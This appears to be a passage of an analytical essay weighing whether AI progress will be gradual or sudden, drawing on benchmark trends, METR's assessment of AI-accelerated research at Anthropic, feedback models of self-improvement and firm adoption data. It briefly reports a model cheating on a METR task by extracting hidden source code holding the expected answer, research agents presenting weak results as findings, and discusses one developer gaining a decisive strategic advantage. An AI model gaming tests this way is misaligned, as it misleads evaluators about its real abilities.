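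Du's objection to the Brier score seems right, so bad scoring can't explain every jump. But loss falls gradually as developers train larger models, and a laboratory will usually approach a tipping point over several models. The gradual view would fail only if a large share of the valuable abilities appeared in one new model, and a sharp rise on one kind of test doesn't show that this will happen.

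### A smooth index

Broad measures of AI have risen much more smoothly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Models that don't do this have gained only 6 points a year.

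Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. So far, progress seems to have sped up without any single model scoring far above the trend. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166. That was 16 points more than GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, a gain of about 15 points a year, and only 2 points more than Claude Fable 5.1. These comparisons are approximate because Epoch has changed the statistical model behind the index, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains.

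OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 three months later. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, that is nine months of progress in three, so by AI Impacts' formula o1 came about half a year early. Greenblatt gave a 10% chance to a jump of two years at the current rate happening before AI research is fully automated. Such a jump would be 28 points, about the distance from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra. People would notice if a single release gained that much, but AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. The rarity of hundred-year jumps in other technologies is therefore weak evidence about the much shorter ones that would matter in AI. For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that AlexNet and the chess programs made jumps of less than ten years.

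An index can also be smooth because it averages many abilities. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A sudden gain in one valuable skill might barely move the total.

Outsiders may also see jumps that insiders don't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation because they point to a general acceleration. Anthropic gave benchmark scores for those internal models to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's internal version of the index has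 risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How long a task AI can do

METR is best known for measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve, which in simplified form is:

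P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. With β equal to 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. But a horizon is only an average. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

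In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, the results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A smooth trend is weak evidence against a jump if the test is unreliable in the range where the jump would appear.

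METR published a new set of tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and that the exponential trend has continued. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people about a working week and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but it fits the earlier data. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, and GPT-6 Astra came out 17 months after o3, so each doubling took just under four months.

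The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. "Useful" is another all-or-nothing measure, so the designs may be getting steadily better even though none has passed yet. If so, the first models that pass could look like a sudden jump.

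Results from ordinary work are also less impressive than the benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from the index and METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as long.

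Part of this gap comes from which people the AI is compared with. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four, though he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself and the two companies' tasks may not be comparable. The gap makes a sudden gain in usefulness more plausible. If one or two weaknesses are holding back otherwise very capable models, fixing them could have an effect like the aeroplane's longer range. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an AI that became reliable enough for a job would probably do it much faster than people from the start.

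### ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest rise in AI scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that measures how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the foundation released the benchmark in March. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

OpenAI also advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the higher score relied on a special harness that rival developers couldn't use, while the 62.7% came from the benchmark's neutral one. Only the lower score belongs in a comparison with the earlier models. Still, the 37-point gap shows that a finished product's performance can jump even when the model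 inside it hasn't changed.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". The rise in the neutral scores looks less abrupt in log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the scores are about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The first gain, 4.5, took roughly four months, and the second, 1.4, took about six weeks, so both were around one unit a month. Three scores from two companies can't establish a trend, but they are what one would expect if some underlying skill had improved steadily and the models had passed through the range where this test is sensitive. The ECI showed no comparable jump over the same months.

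The result is harder for Byrnes to explain than for the gradualists, since he doubts that LLMs can work things out in unfamiliar settings over long projects. But it doesn't refute him, because the puzzles are closed and deterministic, as Live Science notes, and solving one doesn't take a year-long project.

### What would count as evidence of a jump

All of these AI trends come from one family of methods. The leading models since 2019 have nearly all been transformers trained first on human text, with more reinforcement learning in recent years. Within that family, developers have built each generation from the methods of the last, and broad measures have risen without large breaks. This is good evidence that the next LLM will resemble the current one, but much weaker evidence about a system that learns in some other way, just as people could not have predicted the transatlantic flight of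 1919 from eighty years of ocean liner records.

The record of aeroplanes would have given a warning. Grace likewise argues that somebody who had watched rockets gain speed faster than planes could have predicted the jump in missiles in 1957. Anyone who wants early warning about brainlike AI should test it regularly while it is still bad, and plot its scores against the computing power it uses. If it improves over several years and people start to pay for versions that are only decent, Greenblatt will be right about the path, even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm.

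Byrnes's view would gain a lot of support if a new kind of system scored close to zero on broad tests and then overtook the best LLM within a release or two, without a matching increase in computing power. A 28-point rise on the ECI from one LLM to the next would count against continuity, and against Shah and colleagues if the inputs hadn't risen to match, but it wouldn't support the claim that superhuman AI needs a new method. Researchers would have to check the company's unreleased models before calling the rise a jump, because a company that hadn't released several generations of models would produce the same result.

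## Whether AI that does AI research would shorten or remove the intermediate stage

A laboratory could get several unreleased generations ahead of the models its customers use because its AI speeds up research. Each model helps build the next one sooner, so a customer may still be testing one version when the laboratory has finished two more. Progress could then be gradual at first and abrupt later, even if nobody discovers a new kind of algorithm. This depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

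### A model of the feedback

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be all the research that people and AIs have done on it so far. A common assumption is that

A = R^r

The exponent r measures the return on research. Doubling total research makes software four times as efficient when r is 2 and about 1.7 times as efficient when r is 0.8.

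Now suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. For A to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

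2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 57 months | 25 years |

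If r is above 1, progress accelerates until it reaches a limit that the model leaves out. Such a limit must exist, because with r = 2 the software would otherwise double infinitely many times within 41 months. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly unless the laboratory adds chips or people.

### Experiments, chips and people

The model's biggest omission is computing power. An AI with an idea for a better training method still has to test it, which takes chips and time. If a project takes a month of thinking and programming and then a month of experiments, an AI that did the first part instantly would only double the project's speed.

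Experiments use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But there is evidence that algorithms have improved much faster for large models than for small ones, so AI might invent methods that are of little use until the laboratory has more chips.

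AI may also be good at only some parts of the research. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that stage became free, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most on work whose results it can easily check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

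Some of these limits weaken as AI earns money, because laboratories can spend the revenue on chips and data. This is also a feedback loop, but a slower one, because someone has to sell the AI and build the data centres.

### Davidson's framework of 2023

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt at a single model of spending on chips, progress in hardware and algorithms, and the share of research that AI could do. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power in training as AI that could readily do 20% of them. He thought effective computing power would probably grow more than fivefold a year between those two points, and might grow a hundredfold. Getting from the first point to the second would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. In his simulations, automated research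 made this period about 2.5 times shorter.

His probabilities, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, were:

| Time from 20% to 100% automation | All cognitive tasks | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The transition is longer for AI research because he expected AI to automate that field early. By the time AI could do 20% of the tasks in the economy, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up the rest.

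Davidson warned that these numbers weren't robust, and they depend heavily on how hard AGI is to build. His median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations, about 50 billion times as many as GPT-4 needed. If it took only 10^31, he would put the chance that the passage would take under a year at 40% instead of 25%. In 2023 he thought that existing AI couldn't readily automate even 1% of tasks, so he had almost no data on how much AI helps researchers.

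### What r might be

In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that r could well be above 1. If it is, AI that did all AI research could set off runaway progress without additional chips.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, agree that this is hard to rule out, but they doubt that existing data can settle it. They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1. The measures of research effort and of the resulting software improvements are also very imperfect.

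A rough estimate of r depends heavily on the data used. Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list an estimate that efficiency in the first stage of training the largest models grows 2.5-fold a year, which would make r about 0.83, and another that efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. These two values are close to the slowest and fastest cases in the first table, so on current evidence ten doublings could take anywhere from three years to twenty-five.

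### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

The simple model also assumes that research speeds up in proportion to A, which can't be true while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much AI has to help for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips.

They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their calibration, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so for progress to continue at the same rate, those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

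The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, and with r equal to 1, if the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 16 and 22 months. The fourfold gain is probably too high as well, because engineers tend to overestimate their own gains and their labour is only part of what research needs.

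Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger. An average over 16 points could easily hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers were finding the tools much more useful.

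### What AI does in the laboratory

Anthropic has tried to measure the share of its research and development that AI "leads", meaning that the AI does most of the work while a person supervises. Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, reports that this share rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. One Claude agent identified about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents, another investigated how people and AI had done them, and a third rated the AI's contribution on a six-level scale. AI did none of the tasks fully autonomously.

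The rise is striking, but Claude was rating its own company's use of Claude, and a count of tasks doesn't measure how important each one was. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about a third faster.

Code output overstates the effect even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but nobody thinks its models are improving eight times as fast. Laboratories also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and AI seems much worse at this than at programming.

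In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They gave the main question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers, and had worked on the same questions for months, then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

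Both agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, including some that the human reviewers later raised, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in much the same ways.

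The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The researchers include Kapoor and Narayanan, who describe AI as a normal technology and so might be expected to design a test that AI would fail. But the team published the reviews and many of the materials, and the papers seem to have been plainly bad. The more serious limitation is that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the study is good evidence that Opus 4.8 couldn't replace a research team but weaker evidence about the models that laboratories use now.

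### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence since then is the assessment behind METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR's staff studied data on training, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

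Some of METR's other estimates are much lower. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own reservations that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

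Even so, the result surprised people who know the field well. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic has a policy threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company denied in its August risk report that it had reached this threshold. After the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. METR's overall range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, is too wide to settle the question. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the redactions by saying that the details could show competitors how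 to go faster, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

A doubled pace doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because better tools can double the speed of research once without making it keep accelerating. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if each improvement speeds up research enough that the next one takes less time than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a mathematical model, and adds that the self-amplifying stage can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. In the r = 2 example, research is only about 1.4 times as fast during the second doubling as during the first, which observers could easily miss with an uncertainty as large as METR's.

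Informal polls offer some evidence of stronger feedback. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research productivity really doubled, and the newer model scored less than five points higher, the gain would exceed the 15% threshold. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If staff were really 12 times as productive, the company should probably be improving its models at much more than twice the old pace.

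METR found no clear obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and has little confidence in this conclusion.

### Systems that exist but hardly get used

Fast feedback shortens the time in which anyone outside the laboratory can use the weaker systems, but it doesn't remove them, since the laboratory needs each one to build the next. Suppose a firm takes nine months to choose, test and install an AI system, and starts just after the third doubling in the first table. By the time the firm switches the system on, the newest software will be about seven times as efficient as the firm's if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.8.

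Davidson expected a gap of this kind. He roughly guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, but that businesses would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because workers might resist, managers would be cautious, and firms take time to reorganise. Many firms could go from having hardly any AI to superhuman AI, even though every intermediate version had existed somewhere.

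Laboratories may also keep the intermediate versions to themselves. A company with limited chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research, and research becomes more attractive the faster AI improves itself. The Indian Express reports that METR saw data on three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic was already using unreleased models in its own research. This could just be the normal delay before a release, but if AI improved twice as fast, the public would miss twice as much progress during the same delay.

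Developers, however, have a financial reason to sell weaker systems, because the revenue helps pay for stronger ones. If the leader stopped selling, it would lose customers to its competitors. Davidson therefore put only about a 15% chance on AI becoming able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy, though he called that number especially unreliable. So superhuman AI seems unlikely to arrive on this path without useful predecessors, but it is quite plausible that only the laboratory would have the best ones for a few months.

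The feedback could also improve abilities that most customers don't need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become far better than people at optimising software while its help with sales or management improved slowly. Firms would then have plenty of time to get used to weaker AI, but that time could end suddenly if the narrow system discovered, for example, how to make AI learn from much less data. This could lead to something like Byrnes's scenario, except that LLMs would have done much of the research behind their successor.

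### One developer's lead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a gradual takeoff could still leave one developer far ahead of everyone else. A "decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a position strong enough to achieve complete world domination. Kokotajlo reasons, by analogy with historical cases, that a lead of a given length is worth more when technology is changing faster. If software doubles in efficiency once a year, a developer that is six months ahead has software 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer's software 64 times as good, even if its progress is smooth throughout.

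The main reply is that the leader probably couldn't keep its six-month lead. Researchers change jobs, and competitors copy what they can see. A developer that hides its systems gives up income it could spend on chips, and it has to improve faster than all its rivals combined, because they can learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* partly supports this, since in its model shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A developer that isolated itself might then accelerate less than the group it left.

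This reply is good as long as ideas spread about as fast as laboratories produce them, but it gets weaker if AI speeds up research without speeding up that spread. The redactions in METR's assessment show that Anthropic is trying to slow it. The gap between released models is still small. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the models that laboratories keep for their own research, which matter most for Kokotajlo's argument.

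## Which systems are adopted first, and what they are compared with

Customers can choose only among the systems that laboratories release, and they compare each one with what they would otherwise use. When AI improves gradually, that alternative is usually a weaker AI with a person checking its results, so a system that looks like a bargain compared with an employee may not be worth buying over the weaker AI.

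### A worked example

Suppose a firm has three ways to prepare monthly accounts for its clients. The figures are invented. An employee produces work worth 100 and costs 60. A weaker AI with a human checker produces work worth 90, because it handles unusual cases badly, and costs 25. A humanlike AI, meaning one that can fill the employee's whole role, produces work worth 100 and costs 30. But nobody checks it, and it has a 5% chance of losing the firm 200, an average loss of 10.

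| Option | Value | Cost | Average loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Weaker AI with a human checker | 90 | 25 | 0 | 65 |
| Humanlike AI | 100 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Humanlike AI comes out 20 ahead of the employee but 5 behind the weaker AI. A system with the same cost and risk as the humanlike AI must produce work worth more than 80 to replace the employee, and more than 105 to replace the weaker AI. The weaker AI therefore raises the standard from somewhat worse than a person to better than a person. If the weaker AI keeps improving while the humanlike one gets cheaper and safer, the humanlike one may never be the best option.

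The firm also becomes much less tolerant of risk. Humanlike AI is worth choosing over an employee if the chance of the loss is below 15%, but over the weaker AI only if the chance is below 2.5%.

The firm could pay somebody to check the humanlike AI too. If the checker costs 20 and catches every serious mistake, the firm avoids an average loss of only 10, so the net value falls to 50. Checking would pay only if the chance of the loss were above 10%.

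This assumes that the firm bears the loss itself. If the loss falls on clients who can't recover their money, the firm will value the humanlike AI at 70 and choose it over the weaker AI, even though the firm and its clients are worse off by 5 in total. Liability law can therefore change which system firms adopt first. Averages can also mislead, because a small firm might not survive a single loss of 200. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so even a large firm could suffer many such losses at once.

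Humanlike AI has to compete with the weaker AI even at a firm that has never used the weaker AI, as long as the firm could buy it. The firm may be avoiding the weaker AI for reasons such as distrust or the cost of installation, but these would usually count against humanlike AI too.

### Agents against people with tools

Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' study of historical jumps, makes a related argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It concerns agents, which are AI systems that decide for themselves what to do next to reach a goal. Grace points out that "human-level" performance rises as people get better tools. She thinks a superhuman agent should be compared with a person who uses the best non-agentic machines available at the time. An agent that made art would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could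 use an image generator. If people always have a tool version of each new ability, agents may never be overwhelmingly better at important tasks.

Grace lists some advantages that agents would keep. Developers might find that they can't train a system to have a certain ability without making it an agent, so there would be no equivalent tool. An agent also knows the final goal and can fit every small choice to it, while a tool that does one part of the work can't. Finally, using your own ability is smoother than picking up a tool. For example, people who are quick at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but they have little advantage in a big financial decision, because anyone can take a minute to find a calculator. Grace therefore suggests that people with tools might keep doing large, one-off tasks such as advanced science, while agents would be much better at fast-moving work.

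She also thinks agents have a serious disadvantage as employees because nobody understands them well enough to know what they will do. Even an agent that would behave perfectly is a gamble for an employer who can't verify this. In the worked example, the firm would still choose the weaker AI if the 5% reflected only its uncertainty about a system that never causes a loss.

The main reply is that agents save people's time. Grace herself says that this is why anyone wants goal-directed AI, since without it a person has to look at the objective, decide what to do next and ask the tool for it. Suppose an hour-long job consists of 50 minutes of calculating and writing and 10 minutes of deciding what to do next. A tool that makes the first part ten times faster cuts the job to 15 minutes. An agent that makes both parts ten times faster cuts it to 6, which is 2.5 times as fast. If AI then becomes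 another ten times faster, the person with the tool needs 10.5 minutes and the agent needs 36 seconds, making the agent 17.5 times as fast.

Grace's argument therefore gets weaker as AI gets faster, because the person takes up a growing share of the total time. It remains strong for work that is mostly waiting for something else. If a drug trial takes three years, a scientist who spends an extra week on the design hardly delays it. Grace's comparison is still the right one, but many firms can now buy agents, so the alternative to a new agent is often last year's agent with some supervision.

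Grace's point about headroom, the room for improvement above human performance, matters more for the standard of 105. Her example is forks, which may already be 95% as good as they can be. If an employee's accounts are worth 100 and are 95% as good as accounts can be, perfect accounts are worth about 105.3. Even a superhuman AI would then barely justify its extra cost and risk over the weaker AI. Competitive work has much more headroom. A trading firm whose predictions are slightly better than its rivals' may take most of the profit, so it has good reason to buy the strongest system as soon as it can.

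### Falling prices and old habits

The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling quickly, and this can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose the weaker AI's cost of 25 consists of 20 for the checker and 5 for the AI, while the humanlike system's cost of 30 is all spent on AI. If AI prices fall by 20%, both options are worth 66. If they fall to a quarter of their current level, which Genewein and colleagues expect to take a year at most, humanlike AI is worth 82.5 and the weaker AI only 68.75. Lower AI prices favour whichever system needs less human labour, because the checker's wages don't fall.

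But the weaker AI may also come to need less checking. If its next version needed only a quarter as much, its net value would rise to 83.75, putting it slightly ahead again. Whether humanlike AI ever becomes the best option therefore depends on whether AI prices fall faster than the need for human checking. That is hard to forecast, so the claim that humanlike AI will never be the best option is too strong as a general rule.

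Habits and earlier investments also affect the choice. Economists use the term path dependence for cases where early decisions keep shaping later ones after the original reasons have gone. A firm that has trained its staff and written software around one AI system must repeat some of that work to switch. Suppose a better version comes out every year and is worth 5 more per task than the last, while switching costs the firm the equivalent of 20 per task for one year. A firm that switches every year always has the best system but pays 20 a year. Switching every third year gives the lowest total, 11.7 a year, made up of 6.7 in switching costs and 5 from using a system that is, on average, worth that much less than the latest version. The firm will therefore skip two versions out of three, and its staff will see AI improve by 15 every three years instead of by 5 every year.

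Firms can switch most easily between models in the same family. Their software for one LLM usually works with its successor after a few changes, while the kind of brainlike AI Byrnes expects might need new software and new safety checks. This gives existing products an advantage over a new kind of AI that is only slightly better.

However, offices have been organised around people for much longer, with screens, forms, job descriptions and meetings. A system that is humanlike in its role could use all of these as they are, so a manager wouldn't have to reorganise anything. For some firms this would be worth more than the 5 by which humanlike AI loses in the example.

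### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks that developers and firms have too much incentive to build AI that imitates workers. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, he distinguishes AI that replaces what people do from AI that lets them do new things. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, he argues, the Greeks could have had pottery, tunics and horse-drawn carts with almost no labour, but still no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from things that no ancient worker could do.

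Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why people build imitations anyway. Researchers have long treated matching a human as the goal of the field. Managers find it easier to put a machine in a worker's place than to invent a new way of working. The United States also taxes wages more than capital. Suppose 12 of the employee's cost of 60 in the worked example is tax. After costs, the employee's work is worth 40 to the firm but 52 to the country, because the public receives the tax. A machine doing the same work for 55 would be worth 45 to both. The firm would replace the employee and gain 5, but the country would lose 7, assuming the employee's wage reflects what their time is worth elsewhere.

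He calls this a trap because workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change the incentives. The people who own the machines have little reason to change those incentives.

If Brynjolfsson is right, humanlike AI will spread earlier than a comparison of total costs and benefits would suggest. But his distinction is harder to apply in practice. An accountant can use an LLM to take on work she couldn't do before, while her employer uses the same LLM to avoid hiring a second accountant. So the incentives he describes may affect how firms use a system more than which system they buy.

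### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect both kinds of use to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages. New methods are invented, companies turn them into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations change to make good use of them, which takes much longer. Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electric motors. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

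On this view, AI will take decades to transform the economy, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous, and people will spend a growing share of their work directing and checking it. Firms would then compare each new system with a person who already uses AI, and they would do so for much longer than a forecast of the technology alone would suggest.

ChatGPT's rapid early growth is consistent with this, because its users were individuals trying a free website, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that individuals can start using a product quickly. A serious objection is that AI may need less reorganisation than a motor did, because it can increasingly operate the same software that employees use. If an AI could take over an entire job without any changes to the work around it, the history of the motor would be a poor guide. No AI can yet do this for most jobs, including those at Epoch AI.

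### What firms have adopted so far

The best regular data on AI use by American firms come from a survey that the U.S. Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. These figures aren't comparable with older ones because the Bureau asked until November 2025 whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about any business function.

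Under the old question, adoption rose by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year before the change, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), which implies a rise from about 6% to about 10%. It has kept growing under the new question, mainly among larger firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the data the Bureau published on 22 October. Averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

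*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a special supplement to the Census survey, estimates that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. These firms tend to be larger, so they employed 32% of workers. The paper also finds that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

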